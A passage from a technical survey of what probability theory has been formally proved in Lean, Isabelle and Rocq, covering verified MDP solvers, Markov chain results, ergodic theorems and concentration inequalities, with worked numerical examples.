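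*CertRL* proves both algorithms correct in Rocq, using an induction principle for contractions. By this principle, if each round maps a non-empty closed set of value functions into itself, the set contains the limit. According to Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, *CertRL* proves its final policy optimal only among deterministic policies. Their Isabelle proof allows policies that choose actions at random and depend on the whole history. For any such policy and starting state, some policy that depends only on the time and the current state gives the same distribution of states and actions at each time. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward, so the search for an optimal policy can be restricted to the simpler kind.

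Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also produced what they believe were the first verified programs that run these algorithms. In doing so, they repaired a textbook proof about Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses each new value immediately instead of in the next round. The proof assumed without justification that a best decision rule exists at each round. They also had to change the algorithm's last step to prove that its policy is close to optimal.

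They tested the programs on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with limits of four hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each program solved with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Algorithm | PRISM | Verified, floating-point | Verified, exact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value iteration | 35 | 41 | 24 |
| Gauss–Seidel value iteration | 35 | 41 | 19 |
| Policy iteration | 35 | 22 | 14 |
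| Modified policy iteration | 35 | 42 | 27 |

The verified programs compare well with PRISM when they use floating-point arithmetic, but the formal guarantee then no longer applies because rounding errors can accumulate. The exact programs keep the guarantee by storing every number as a fraction, but they are slow because the fractions get longer with each round. Storm, an unverified model checker, solved 29 problems in its exact mode.

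Combining the two approaches avoids most of this overhead. An ordinary floating-point program, written in Rust, computes an answer, and the verified exact program performs one final round on it. If that round changes the values by less than a known threshold, the resulting policy is provably close to optimal. An error in the Rust program could therefore prevent certification but not produce a false certificate. The better version of this combination solved 40 of the 47 problems. However, all the programs need an explicit list of states and assume that the agent can always see which state it is in.

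### Chains in Lean

Mathlib provides Markov kernels and trajectory measures, but much less of the theory of Markov chains. The name `IsMarkovKernel` can be misleading. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that it requires only that the kernel's measures be probability measures, and does not restrict how a process depends on its past.

The November 2026 version of *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* lists five theorems on Markov chains that it does not derive:

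- the strong Markov property
- recurrence criteria
- uniqueness of the stationary distribution
- the ergodic theorem
- convergence to equilibrium

For each of these five theorems, the library defines a structure that has the textbook conclusion as one of its fields, and the formal theorem only returns that field. To apply the convergence theorem to the weather chain, a user would first have to prove that the weather chain converges. The library labels the theorems it takes directly from Mathlib, and these five are not among them, which suggests that Mathlib did not have them in a usable form.

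Other Lean projects do prove two of the five for finite chains. Zhang proves that an irreducible, aperiodic chain has a unique stationary distribution and converges to it at a geometric rate. The proof generalizes the argument about fresh draws. It finds a number of steps N, an ε > 0 and a distribution ν such that the chain, from any starting state, is in each state j after N steps with probability at least ε · ν(j). Every N steps can therefore be treated as including a fresh draw from ν with probability at least ε, and the result follows from Banach's theorem. For the weather chain, N is 1, ε is 0.6 and ν is the stationary distribution. Zhang needed the theorem to study Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from successive states of a chain.

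*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) proves the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which says that every irreducible non-negative matrix T has a largest eigenvalue r > 0 with a positive eigenvector that is unique up to scaling. If each column of T sums to 1, then r is 1, and the eigenvector whose entries sum to 1 is the chain's only stationary distribution. The theorem doesn't assume aperiodicity, so it also covers a chain whose state strictly alternates from day to day.

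To find r, the proof takes the smallest ratio (Tx)ᵢ/xᵢ among the entries where xᵢ > 0 and maximizes it over all distributions x. For the weather chain, the distribution (½, ½) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one step, so its smallest ratio is 0.8. The stationary distribution gives 1, the maximum. This step was difficult in Lean because the smallest ratio can jump when an entry of x reaches 0. Cipollina and colleagues proved that it can only jump upwards at such a point, which is enough for a maximum to exist.

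They apply the theorem to Boltzmann machines, networks of on/off units that update at random. The main theorem as printed establishes only irreducibility, aperiodicity and uniqueness of the stationary distribution, although their abstract also claims convergence to that distribution. A separate result shows that the averages used in one training method approach their equilibrium values as the number of updates grows. In December 2025, they were preparing to submit the Perron–Frobenius proof to Mathlib.

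Combining these developments would take work. Both projects use Mathlib's kernels but state their uniqueness theorems for matrices. The rows sum to 1 in Zhang's matrices, while the columns sum to 1 in those of Cipollina and colleagues. The Lean library that comes with *What the occupation law of a finite Markov chain determines* (2026) also uses a different version of Lean (4.33.1) from the finance library (4.35.0).

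The strong Markov property and the recurrence criteria appear to have no published Lean proofs as of November 2026. In discrete time, neither should require much new theory. A finite stopping time has countably many possible values, and Marion's theorem about restarting from a history covers each one. The visit-counting test for recurrence then follows from the geometric series above. The remaining theorem, the ergodic theorem, concerns a single path instead of a distribution. For the weather chain, it implies that the fraction of good days almost surely tends to 2/3.

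## What has been proved about long-run averages?

Ergodic theory studies when an average over time along one path, such as the fraction of good days in the weather chain, equals an average over all possible states. Isabelle has a large formalization of the subject. Mathlib has a smaller one, which as of July 2026 appears to include the central result, Birkhoff's theorem.

### Measure-preserving maps and ergodicity

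Let μ be a probability measure on a space X, and let T be a measurable map from X to itself. T *preserves* μ if μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every event A, where T⁻¹(A) is the set of points that T sends into A. Equivalently, if x has law μ, so does T(x). Mathlib's *Measure preserving maps*, which is partly based on an Isabelle formalization, also covers maps from one space to another.

For example, take a circle of circumference 1, label its points by the numbers from 0 up to 1, and let T(x) = x + θ, dropping the whole-number part. This rotation preserves length, and only the starting point is random.

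Random processes fit the same framework when X is the space of whole paths and the map on X is the *shift*, which deletes the first state and so turns (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) into (x₁, x₂, x₃, …). If the first day's weather has the stationary distribution, the shift preserves the trajectory measure of the weather chain.

An event A is *invariant* if T⁻¹(A) = A, and T is *ergodic* if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. Rotation by ½ is not ergodic, because the arcs from 0 to ¼ and from ½ to ¾ together form an invariant set of probability ½. The shift is also not ergodic for the coin whose bias is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The event that the long-run fraction of heads is 0.9 has probability ½, and it is invariant because deleting the first toss does not change that fraction.

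In *Ergodic maps / measures*, Nash (2022) proposed a two-part definition of ergodicity for Lean, in which `pre_ergodic` is the condition on invariant sets and `ergodic` adds that T preserves μ. Mathlib's *Ergodic maps and measures* also defines quasi-ergodic maps, which replace measure preservation with the weaker condition that T⁻¹(A) has measure 0 whenever A does. For both kinds of map, Mathlib has a proof that an invariant function is constant almost everywhere.

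### The mean ergodic theorem

For a function f on X, let

Aₙf(x) = [ f(x) + f(T(x)) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(x)) ] / n.

Mathlib calls the time average over n steps `birkhoffAverage`. One question in *time averages for ergodic theorems?* (Kudryashov, 2023) was whether to allow n = 0. Mathlib's definition allows it and sets the average to 0 in that case.

On L², the map U that sends f to f∘T is linear and does not increase norms. By von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem of 1932, Aₙf converges in L² to the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions that U leaves unchanged. If T is ergodic, those functions are the constants, so the limit is the expectation of f.

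The proof writes f as a function that U leaves unchanged plus a limit of functions of the form g − Ug. For g − Ug, the sum telescopes and the average is (g − Uⁿg)/n, which tends to 0. The decomposition exists because U leaves unchanged any h perpendicular to every g − Ug. Taking g = h shows that the inner product of h and Uh is ‖h‖², and since ‖Uh‖ ≤ ‖h‖, it follows that Uh = h. Mathlib's *Von Neumann Mean Ergodic Theorem in a Hilbert Space* proves the theorem for any linear map of norm at most 1 on a Hilbert space.

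Convergence in L² means that the squared error, averaged over all starting points, tends to 0. This leaves open whether the averages along any single path converge.

### Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality

Birkhoff's pointwise theorem of 1931 answers that question. If f is integrable, Aₙf(x) converges for almost every x, and UCLA's *MATH 275B notes* add convergence in L¹. The limit is the conditional expectation of f given the invariant events. In Atlas, a Lean project outside Mathlib, this is `μ[g | invariantMeasurableSpace m₀ T]` for a function g. For the coin of unknown bias, the fraction of heads tends to 0.9 or 0.1, not to the overall probability of ½. If T is ergodic, the limit is the ordinary expectation.

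Birkhoff used a different argument, but modern proofs usually rely on the maximal ergodic theorem, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Maximal ergodic theorem* credits to Yosida and Kakutani. Let Sₙ = n · Aₙf, and let E be the set of points where Sₙ > 0 for some n ≥ 1. By the theorem, the integral of f over E is at least 0.

To prove this, let Zₙ be the largest of 0, S₁, …, Sₙ. Where Zₙ is positive, it equals some Sₖ, and

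Sₖ(x) = f(x) + Sₖ₋₁(T(x)) ≤ f(x) + Zₙ(T(x)),

with S₀ = 0. So f ≥ Zₙ − Zₙ∘T at these points. Everywhere else Zₙ = 0, so Zₙ − Zₙ∘T is at most 0. The integral of f over the points where Zₙ > 0 is therefore at least the integral of Zₙ − Zₙ∘T over the whole space, which is 0 because T preserves μ. Letting n tend to infinity gives the result.

Applying it to |f| − α, for a number α > 0, gives the *maximal inequality*:

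μ(Aₙ|f| > α for some n) ≤ (1/α) ∫ |f| dμ.

Birkhoff's theorem then follows in three steps:

1. Let f′ = h + g − g∘T, where h is invariant and integrable and g is bounded. Its averages are h + (g − g∘Tⁿ)/n, which converge to h.
2. By the argument for the mean ergodic theorem, for any integrable f and any ε > 0 there is such an f′ with ∫ |f − f′| dμ ≤ ε.
3. By the maximal inequality, outside an event of probability at most ε/α, every average of f − f′ is at most α in size. The averages of f′ converge, so the averages of f eventually vary by at most about 2α. Since ε and α can be as small as we like, the averages of f converge almost everywhere.

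### A quarter of the time in a quarter of the circle

Let θ be irrational, and let f be 1 on the arc from 0 to ¼ and 0 elsewhere. Then Aₙf(x) is the fraction of the first n positions that lie in the arc. If the rotation is ergodic, this fraction tends to ¼ for almost every starting point x.

Mathlib's *Ergodicity from minimality* contains the criterion that multiplication by an element a of a compact group is ergodic exactly when the powers of a are dense. The circle is a compact group under addition, so rotation by an irrational θ is ergodic if the multiples of θ come arbitrarily close to every point. For any N, if the circle is divided into N arcs of length 1/N, two of the first N + 1 multiples fall in the same arc, so their difference is a rotation by less than 1/N. This difference is not 0, because θ is irrational, so repeating it moves round the circle in steps shorter than 1/N.

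With θ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the path from 0 visits 0, 0.618, 0.236, 0.854, 0.472, 0.090 and so on. Three of its first 10 positions lie in the arc, as do 27 of its first 100.

Birkhoff's theorem covers almost every starting point, but 0 might be an exception. For an arc, a short argument rules out exceptions. For any starting point x and any small δ > 0, there is a starting point x′ within δ of x for which the theorem holds both for the arc shortened by δ at each end and for the arc lengthened by δ at each end. The paths from x and x′ always stay the same distance apart, so the long-run fraction of time that the path from x spends in the original arc is between ¼ − 2δ and ¼ + 2δ.

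*On pointwise convergence problems, part II* (Mirek, 2023) recounts that Khinchin proved in 1933 that the same limit holds for any measurable set and almost every start. For less regular sets, the limit can fail from some starts. If we remove from the quarter arc every position on the path from 0, the remaining set still has length ¼, because the path has only countably many positions. But the path from 0 never visits that set. A safety proof about a system that starts in one known state therefore needs more than Birkhoff's theorem.

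### No rate of convergence

None of these theorems bounds the error after n steps, and no bound that depends only on n could hold for every ergodic map. For any n, if θ is irrational and between 0 and 1/(8n), a path that starts between 0 and ⅛ moves less than ⅛ in n steps, so it stays in the quarter arc throughout. The observed fraction after n steps is therefore 1 instead of ¼ with probability at least ⅛.

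The maximal inequality holds at finite times. Suppose a machine's daily repair cost is never negative and has expectation 0.01, and that shifting the sequence of costs by one day doesn't change its law. Then the probability that the running average ever exceeds ½ is at most 0.02. However, this bound doesn't shrink if we ignore the first thousand days. Bounds that tighten with the number of steps need further assumptions, such as independence.

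Ergodicity also has to be proved for each system. For the circle this took a short argument about multiples of θ, but there may be no similarly short proof for a detailed model of a machine and its surroundings. Even the assumption that T preserves a probability measure can fail. The delivery robot takes the shortcut less often as it gains experience, so the law of its behaviour changes over time.

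A long-run average can also be the wrong measure of safety. If a robot crashes on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the fraction of days with a crash tends to 0, even though the robot crashes infinitely many times.

### Kingman's theorem and products of random matrices

Suppose the state of a system is a vector, and each day a random matrix multiplies it. After n days the state has been multiplied by the product Aₙ⋯A₁, and the norm of this product is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the almost-sure limit of (1/n) log ‖Aₙ⋯A₁‖. If it is negative, every starting vector shrinks exponentially fast.

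Birkhoff's theorem gives the growth rate of a product of numbers, because the logarithm of the product is a sum, but it gives only an upper bound for matrices, because ‖AB‖ can be smaller than ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. Suppose each day's matrix, with equal probability, either doubles the first coordinate and halves the second or does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 2, so the upper bound, which is the average of log₂ ‖Aᵢ‖, is 1. After n days, the product has norm 2^|D|, where D is the number of days of the first kind minus the number of the second. Since D/n tends to 0, the actual growth rate is 0.

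Kingman's subadditive theorem covers this case. Gouëzel, in *Theory Kingman*, defines a *subcocycle* as a sequence of integrable functions uₙ such that

uₙ₊ₘ(x) ≤ uₙ(x) + uₘ(Tⁿ(x)).

If x is the sequence of matrices and T is the shift, log ‖Aₙ⋯A₁‖ satisfies this inequality, and it is a subcocycle if these logarithms are integrable. By Kingman's theorem, uₙ/n converges almost everywhere, and also in L¹ if the limit of E[uₙ]/n is not −∞.

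That limit exists because T preserves expectations, so E[uₙ₊ₘ] ≤ E[uₙ] + E[uₘ]. By Fekete's lemma, E[uₙ]/n then converges to its infimum over n, so every n gives an upper bound on the average growth rate. In the example above, with logarithms to base 2, the bounds for one, two and four days are 1, 0.5 and 0.375. If the shift is ergodic, a negative bound for a single n proves that the system shrinks.

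Half of Kingman's theorem follows from Birkhoff's. Gouëzel cuts the first n steps into blocks of length N, does this for each of the N possible offsets, and averages the results. This bounds uₙ by the sum of the values of u_N/N along the path, plus terms near the two ends that become negligible after division by n. In the ergodic case, Birkhoff's theorem then implies that, for every N, uₙ/n is eventually at most slightly more than E[u_N]/N. The other half, that uₙ/n cannot stay below the infimum of E[u_N]/N over all N, is harder to prove.

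Textbooks usually require the subadditive inequality only almost everywhere, but Gouëzel requires it at every point to simplify the proofs. To get from the weaker condition to the stronger one, Gouëzel replaces each uₙ in turn with the smallest value allowed by all ways of splitting n into two earlier times. The new functions satisfy the inequality everywhere and equal the old ones almost everywhere.

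Le's *Strong Law of Large Numbers and Kingman Subadditive Ergodic Theorem* uses Kingman's theorem to prove Furstenberg and Kesten's theorem that Lyapunov exponents exist for random matrices. Finding the sign of an exponent takes a separate proof. Costa and Lopes Dias (2025) use a theorem of Furstenberg to show that the exponent is positive for the random Fibonacci sequence, which adds or subtracts terms at random instead of always adding them.

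### Gouëzel's Isabelle entry

Kingman's theorem is part of Gouëzel's *Ergodic theory in Isabelle*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs. The table gives the main results in their usual textbook form. Unless otherwise noted, T is a map that preserves a probability measure μ.

| Result | Content |
|---|---|
| Poincaré recurrence | Almost every point of an event A returns to A infinitely often |
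| Kac's formula | If T is ergodic and μ(A) > 0, the average return time to A is 1/μ(A) |
| Birkhoff's theorem | Averages of an integrable function converge almost everywhere and in L¹ |
| Atkinson's lemma | If T is ergodic and f has expectation 0, the sums Sₙ almost surely come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often |
| Kingman's theorem | uₙ/n converges for every subcocycle |
| Gouëzel–Karlsson theorem | Almost surely, at many times n, a subcocycle is nearly additive at every time up to n |
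| Kohlberg–Neyman theorem | If a map F of Euclidean space never increases distances, Fⁿ(x)/n converges |
| Growth of normalizing sequences | If Sₙ/Bₙ has a non-trivial limiting distribution, Bₙ grows at most polynomially |

The golden rotation illustrates Kac's formula. A path that starts in the quarter arc first returns to it after 2, 3 or 5 steps, and the starting points for these return times have total lengths of about 0.014, 0.104 and 0.132. The sum 2 × 0.014 + 3 × 0.104 + 5 × 0.132 is 1, and dividing it by the arc's length, 0.25, gives an average return time of 4 steps. The formula also gives the average return time of 1.5 days calculated earlier for good weather.

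The entry also treats infinite measures, where recurrence can fail, as it does for the map x ↦ x + 1 on the real line. Gouëzel therefore develops a theory of *conservative* maps, for which recurrence holds. Another section covers the shift on an infinite product measure. This shift is ergodic by Kolmogorov's zero–one law, so Birkhoff's theorem implies the strong law of large numbers for independent, identically distributed variables.

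The last two results, on subcocycles and normalizing sequences, come from research papers of 2015 and 2018. In his abstract, Gouëzel reports complete formal proofs of both papers' main theorems and mentions no corrections to them. The 2015 paper also applies its result to describe the long-run behaviour of random compositions of maps that do not increase distances. According to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Gouezel_Karlsson*, this application was not formalized in Isabelle because it needed too many further notions.

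### Birkhoff's theorem in Lean

The mean ergodic theorem was formalized in Lean first, in a contribution that Kudryashov opened in July 2023. That month, participants at a Lorentz Center workshop began a separate project on Birkhoff's theorem, listed on Reservoir as *Birkhoff's ergodic theorem in Lean 4*.

In June 2024, Viana Reis announced a complete proof of the Birkhoff ergodic theorem in another repository and asked how to move it into Mathlib (*Birkhoff Ergodic Theorem*, 2024). By May 2025, Lean and Mathlib had changed so much that Oliver Butterley spent hours updating the code and still had three gaps marked `sorry`, which Viana Reis then filled with proofs. Butterley submitted the main theorem to Mathlib in July 2025.

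The original proof assumed that f was measurable as well as integrable. In Mathlib, an integrable function need only equal a measurable one almost everywhere. Butterley removed the extra assumption by replacing f with such a measurable function, f̃. The set where f and f̃ differ has measure 0, and because T preserves μ, the set of points that land there after k steps also has measure 0. The union of these sets over all k has measure 0 too, and outside it every average of f equals the corresponding average of f̃.

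Butterley's version was for real-valued functions. In *Birkhoff ergodic theorem* (Kudryashov, 2023), a discussion about functions with values in a Banach space, Gouëzel knew only of proofs that treat real functions first, then approximate a vector-valued function by a simple one and apply the real theorem to the norm of the error. In December 2025, Viana Reis added a Lean proof of the maximal inequality to the discussion, along with a plan for the three-step argument above, which works directly for vectors because it uses only norms.

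By July 2026, Morrison's note *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem* listed Birkhoff's theorem as part of Mathlib. It also posed an unsolved Lean problem, a harder theorem about averages over times such as 1, 4, 9 and 16 instead of every time. Kingman's theorem appears to have no published Lean proof as of October 2026.

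## Which bounds on the probability of rare deviations are available?

Concentration inequalities bound the probability that a random quantity is far from its expectation. Unlike Birkhoff's theorem, they give error bounds after a finite number of steps. Mathlib has the standard inequalities for sums, including sums of dependent terms, while Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) has sharper ones for rare events.

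### The Chernoff method

Suppose a player tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, winning 1 for heads and losing 1 for tails. The total winnings S have expectation 0 and variance 10,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that S is at least ε away from its expectation is at most the variance divided by ε². For ε = 300 this bound is 1/9, or about 0.11, but the probability that S is at least 300 is about 0.0014.

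The Chernoff method gives a better bound in three steps:

1. Exponentiate. For any s > 0, X ≥ ε exactly when e^(sX) ≥ e^(sε).
2. Apply Markov's inequality to e^(sX), which gives P(X ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sε) · E[e^(sX)].
3. Choose the s that makes the right side smallest.

As a function of s, E[e^(sX)] is the *moment generating function* of X. For a sum of independent variables, it is the product of their moment generating functions. For one toss it is (eˢ + e⁻ˢ)/2, which is at most e^(s²/2), so

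P(S ≥ 300) ≤ exp(−300s + 5,000s²).

The right side is smallest at s = 0.03, where it equals exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The advantage over Chebyshev's inequality grows with the deviation. For a deviation of 600, this bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and Chebyshev's is about 0.028.

*Chernoff bound on the upper/lower tail of a real random variable* added Steps 1 and 2 to Mathlib as a general theorem. The user still has to choose s.

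### Sub-Gaussian variables and Hoeffding's inequality

If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, then E[e^(sX)] = e^(vs²/2). The best choice is s = ε/v, as the lecture notes *Lecture 20* show, and the bound is exp(−ε²/(2v)). The calculation also works if E[e^(sX)] is smaller than the Gaussian value, which motivates a definition. A random variable X is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter c if, for every real s, e^(sX) is integrable and

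E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(cs²/2).

It follows that X has expectation 0 and that P(X ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2c)) for every ε ≥ 0. Mathlib's `HasSubgaussianMGF` has one field for integrability and one for the bound on the moment generating function. The integrability field is necessary because Mathlib sets an undefined expectation to 0, which would satisfy the bound. According to Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables*, authors use "sub-Gaussian" for five properties, which for variables with mean 0 are equivalent only up to constant factors. Mathlib implements only the property above, so a constant from a textbook may need converting.

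By *Hoeffding's lemma*, if E[X] = 0 and X almost surely lies between a and b, then X is sub-Gaussian with parameter ((b − a)/2)². For a fair coin toss worth 1 or −1, the parameter is 1. A standard proof bounds the second derivative of log E[e^(sX)] with respect to s. This derivative is the variance of X after reweighting the outcomes in proportion to e^(sX), and the variance of any variable confined to an interval of length b − a is at most ((b − a)/2)². The logarithm and its first derivative are both 0 at s = 0, so integrating twice gives the result.

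The parameters of independent variables add up. *Hoeffding's inequality* in Mathlib therefore takes independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ, sub-Gaussian with parameters c₁, …, cₙ, and gives, for every ε ≥ 0,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε² / (2(c₁ + … + cₙ))).

Without independence, Mathlib's rule for the sum of two variables gives the larger parameter (√c₁ + √c₂)². If the player tosses once and counts the result 10,000 times, repeated use of this rule gives a parameter of 10⁸ instead of 10,000. The bound on the probability of winning at least 300 is then 0.9996. Any valid bound must be at least ½, because that is the true probability.

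### Azuma–Hoeffding for dependent increments

Now suppose the player may stake any amount from 0 to 1 on each toss and may base it on earlier results. The total winnings are still a martingale, but the amounts won on different tosses are no longer independent. Mathlib covers this case by defining "sub-Gaussian" for Markov kernels, as Degenne did with independence.

Let κ be a kernel from a space T to Ω, and let ν be a measure on T. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter c with respect to κ and ν if:

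1. For every real s, e^(sX) is integrable when one draws t from ν and then an outcome from κ(t).
2. For ν-almost every t, the expectation of e^(sX) under κ(t) is at most e^(cs²/2) for all real s.

If T has a single point, this is the ordinary definition. If κ is `condExpKernel` for a sigma-algebra ℬ, it means that E[e^(sX) | ℬ] ≤ e^(cs²/2) almost surely. The second condition requires one exceptional set that works for all s, but a lemma in Mathlib lets users check each rational s separately. Degenne's first condition originally required only that e^(sX) be integrable under κ(t) for almost every t. He strengthened it because he could not prove the rule for sums from the weaker version. By that rule, if X is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₁ in a first random step, and Y is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₂ in a second step that may depend on the first, then X + Y is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₁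 + c₂.

The *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality* applies the rule repeatedly. Let Y₀, Y₁, … be a process adapted to a filtration ℱ on a standard Borel probability space. Suppose that Y₀ is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₀, and that for 1 ≤ i < n, Yᵢ is conditionally sub-Gaussian given ℱᵢ₋₁ with parameter cᵢ, which must be a fixed number. Then for every ε ≥ 0,

P(Y₀ + … + Yₙ₋₁ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε² / (2(c₀ + … + cₙ₋₁))).

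The proof is by induction. Let Sₖ = Y₀ + … + Yₖ₋₁, and suppose that Sₖ is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₀ + … + cₖ₋₁.

1. Sₖ is known at time k − 1, so it comes out of the conditional expectation:
 E[e^(s(Sₖ + Yₖ)) | ℱₖ₋₁] = e^(sSₖ) · E[e^(sYₖ) | ℱₖ₋₁] ≤ e^(sSₖ) · e^(cₖs²/2).
2. Taking expectations of both sides and using the induction hypothesis shows that Sₖ₊₁ is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₀ + … + cₖ.
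3. After the last step of the induction, the Chernoff method applies to Sₙ.

Mathlib does this with two lemmas. One treats Sₖ as a variable on the space whose events are those of ℱₖ₋₁, and the other adds Yₖ using the conditional kernel. The argument also proves Hoeffding's inequality as a special case. In a Lean community discussion (2024), Degenne recalled submitting a proof of Hoeffding's inequality alone and Gouëzel objecting that the same proof would also work for martingales.

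For the player with variable stakes, each increment lies between −1 and 1 and has conditional mean 0. If each increment has parameter 1, the 10,000 parameters sum to 10,000, and the probability of winning at least 300 is again at most exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, whatever the betting strategy. Chebyshev's inequality still gives a bound of 0.11, because martingale increments are uncorrelated and so the variance is at most 10,000.

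Textbooks usually state Azuma–Hoeffding for bounded increments, as in this example. Deriving this form from Mathlib's version requires a conditional form of Hoeffding's lemma. Degenne told the Lean community in 2025 that someone might have to add that lemma, and the April 2026 documentation of Mathlib's sub-Gaussian file does not include it. The proof should be short. For almost every outcome, `condExpKernel` gives a probability measure under which the next increment lies between −1 and 1 and has mean 0, so the ordinary lemma applies to each measure.

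### Bernstein and Bennett for rare events

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each variable, so it is weak for rare events. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 deliveries and damages each parcel independently with probability 0.001, so the expected number of damaged parcels is 10. Each delivery adds 0 or 1 to the count, so its parameter is ¼, and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of 30 or more damaged parcels is exp(−20²/5,000), or about 0.92. Even Chebyshev's inequality gives a tighter bound, 0.025.

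Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities also use the size of typical fluctuations. Karayel and Tan (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities*, prove both in Isabelle under the same hypotheses. X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and have integrable squares, every Xᵢ is almost surely at most B for some B > 0, and t ≥ 0. Let V = E[X₁²] + … + E[Xₙ²], and let D be the sum of the Xᵢ minus its expectation. Then

- Bennett: P(D ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(V/B²) · h(tB/V)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.
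- Bernstein: P(D ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2(V + tB/3))).

For the robot, B = 1, V = 10 and t = 20. Bernstein's bound is exp(−12), or about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and Bennett's is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The proof of Bennett's inequality uses the fact that (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² increases with x. For s > 0 and X ≤ B, this gives

e^(sX) ≤ 1 + sX + X² · (e^(sB) − 1 − sB)/B².

Taking expectations bounds the moment generating function in terms of E[X²]. The Chernoff method with s = ln(1 + tB/V)/B then gives the result. Bernstein's inequality follows from h(u) ≥ u²/(2(1 + u/3)).

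V is a sum of second moments, not variances. For a sensor whose readings lie between 99 and 101, the second moment is about 10,000, while the variance is at most 1. It is therefore better to subtract the mean from each variable first and check that B is still an upper bound for the centred variables. The Xᵢ need not be bounded below.

*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) proves a one-sided Bernstein inequality in Lean for variables that take the values 0 and 1. According to its appendix on the formalization, from August 2026, the proof starts from first principles instead of importing the result, which suggests that Mathlib had no suitable version. Affeldt and colleagues formalized Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities in Rocq in 2025, according to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025).

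### Functions other than sums

*McDiarmid's inequality* covers any measurable function f of independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ that no single variable affects much. If changing only Xᵢ changes f by at most cᵢ, then for every ε > 0,

P(f − E[f] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

Suppose the robot's 10,000 deliveries go to independently chosen addresses, and let f be the number of different addresses it visits. Changing one delivery's address changes f by at most 1, so the probability that f exceeds its expectation by 300 or more is at most exp(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. We can prove this without knowing the expectation.

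The textbook proof reveals the variables one at a time. The conditional expectations of f form a martingale, and, given the past, its i-th increment lies in an interval of length cᵢ. By Hoeffding's lemma, the increment is conditionally sub-Gaussian with parameter cᵢ²/4, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives the bound. Karayel and Tan prove the theorem in Isabelle, and Sonoda and colleagues in a Lean package. The Lean proof avoids conditional expectations because their abstract definition makes them hard to calculate with. It integrates over the variables not yet revealed and uses independence to show that the results form a martingale.

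Sonoda and colleagues needed McDiarmid's inequality for a *uniform* bound, one that covers many functions at once. Without such a bound, a developer who tests many systems and picks the one with the fewest errors would be too optimistic about it. For finitely many systems, adding up the Hoeffding bounds is enough, and Bagnall and Stewart proved a uniform bound this way in Rocq in 2019. To be 99% confident that every system's true error rate exceeds its observed rate by less than 0.03, the developer needs 2,559 independent tests for a single system and only 10,234 per system for a million systems.

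For infinitely many functions, the sum of the bounds is useless. Sonoda and colleagues consider a countable family of measurable functions with values between −b and b, and n independent draws from one distribution. Let U be the largest difference, over the whole family, between a function's observed average and its expectation. Their theorem is

P(U ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²n / (2b²)).

R is the family's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise. It is the expected value of the largest absolute average over the family when each observed value is multiplied by an independent random sign. A separate argument shows that E[U] ≤ 2R. Changing one draw changes U by at most 2b/n, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that U exceeds E[U] by at least ε. With b = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.03, the bound is again exp(−4.5). The theorem extends to uncountable families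 whose functions depend continuously on a parameter, if some countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others.

When the randomness is Gaussian, f doesn't have to be bounded. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, a Lean package written largely by AI agents under human direction, consider a function f of n independent standard Gaussian variables. If moving the input by a distance d changes f by at most L · d, for some L > 0, then for every t > 0,

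P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2L²)).

The bound does not depend on n. For example, the length of a noise vector with 10,000 coordinates is about 100, and it is within 3 of its expectation with probability at least 0.97. The proof first shows that f − E[f] is sub-Gaussian with parameter L². This step uses the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which bounds a measure of how unevenly f² is spread by the average squared gradient of f. Zhang and colleagues derive that inequality from a version for coin tosses, using the central limit theorem.

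The table shows where these results are proved. "Main" means Mathlib or Isabelle's standard probability library. A dash means that no proof appears in the developments above or in the survey of formalized inequalities by Sonoda and colleagues.

| Inequality | Lean | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, Chebyshev | Main | Main | Package |
| Hoeffding | Main | Main | Package |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | Main | — | — |
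| Bernstein | Package, 0/1 variables only | AFP | Package |
| Bennett | — | AFP | — |
| McDiarmid | Package | AFP | — |
| Uniform deviation | Package | — | Package, finite families only |
| Gaussian Lipschitz | Package | — | — |

None of the three surveyed systems has matrix versions, which bound the largest eigenvalue of a sum of random matrices. No published formal proof of one seems to exist as of October 2026.

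### Bounds that hold at all times

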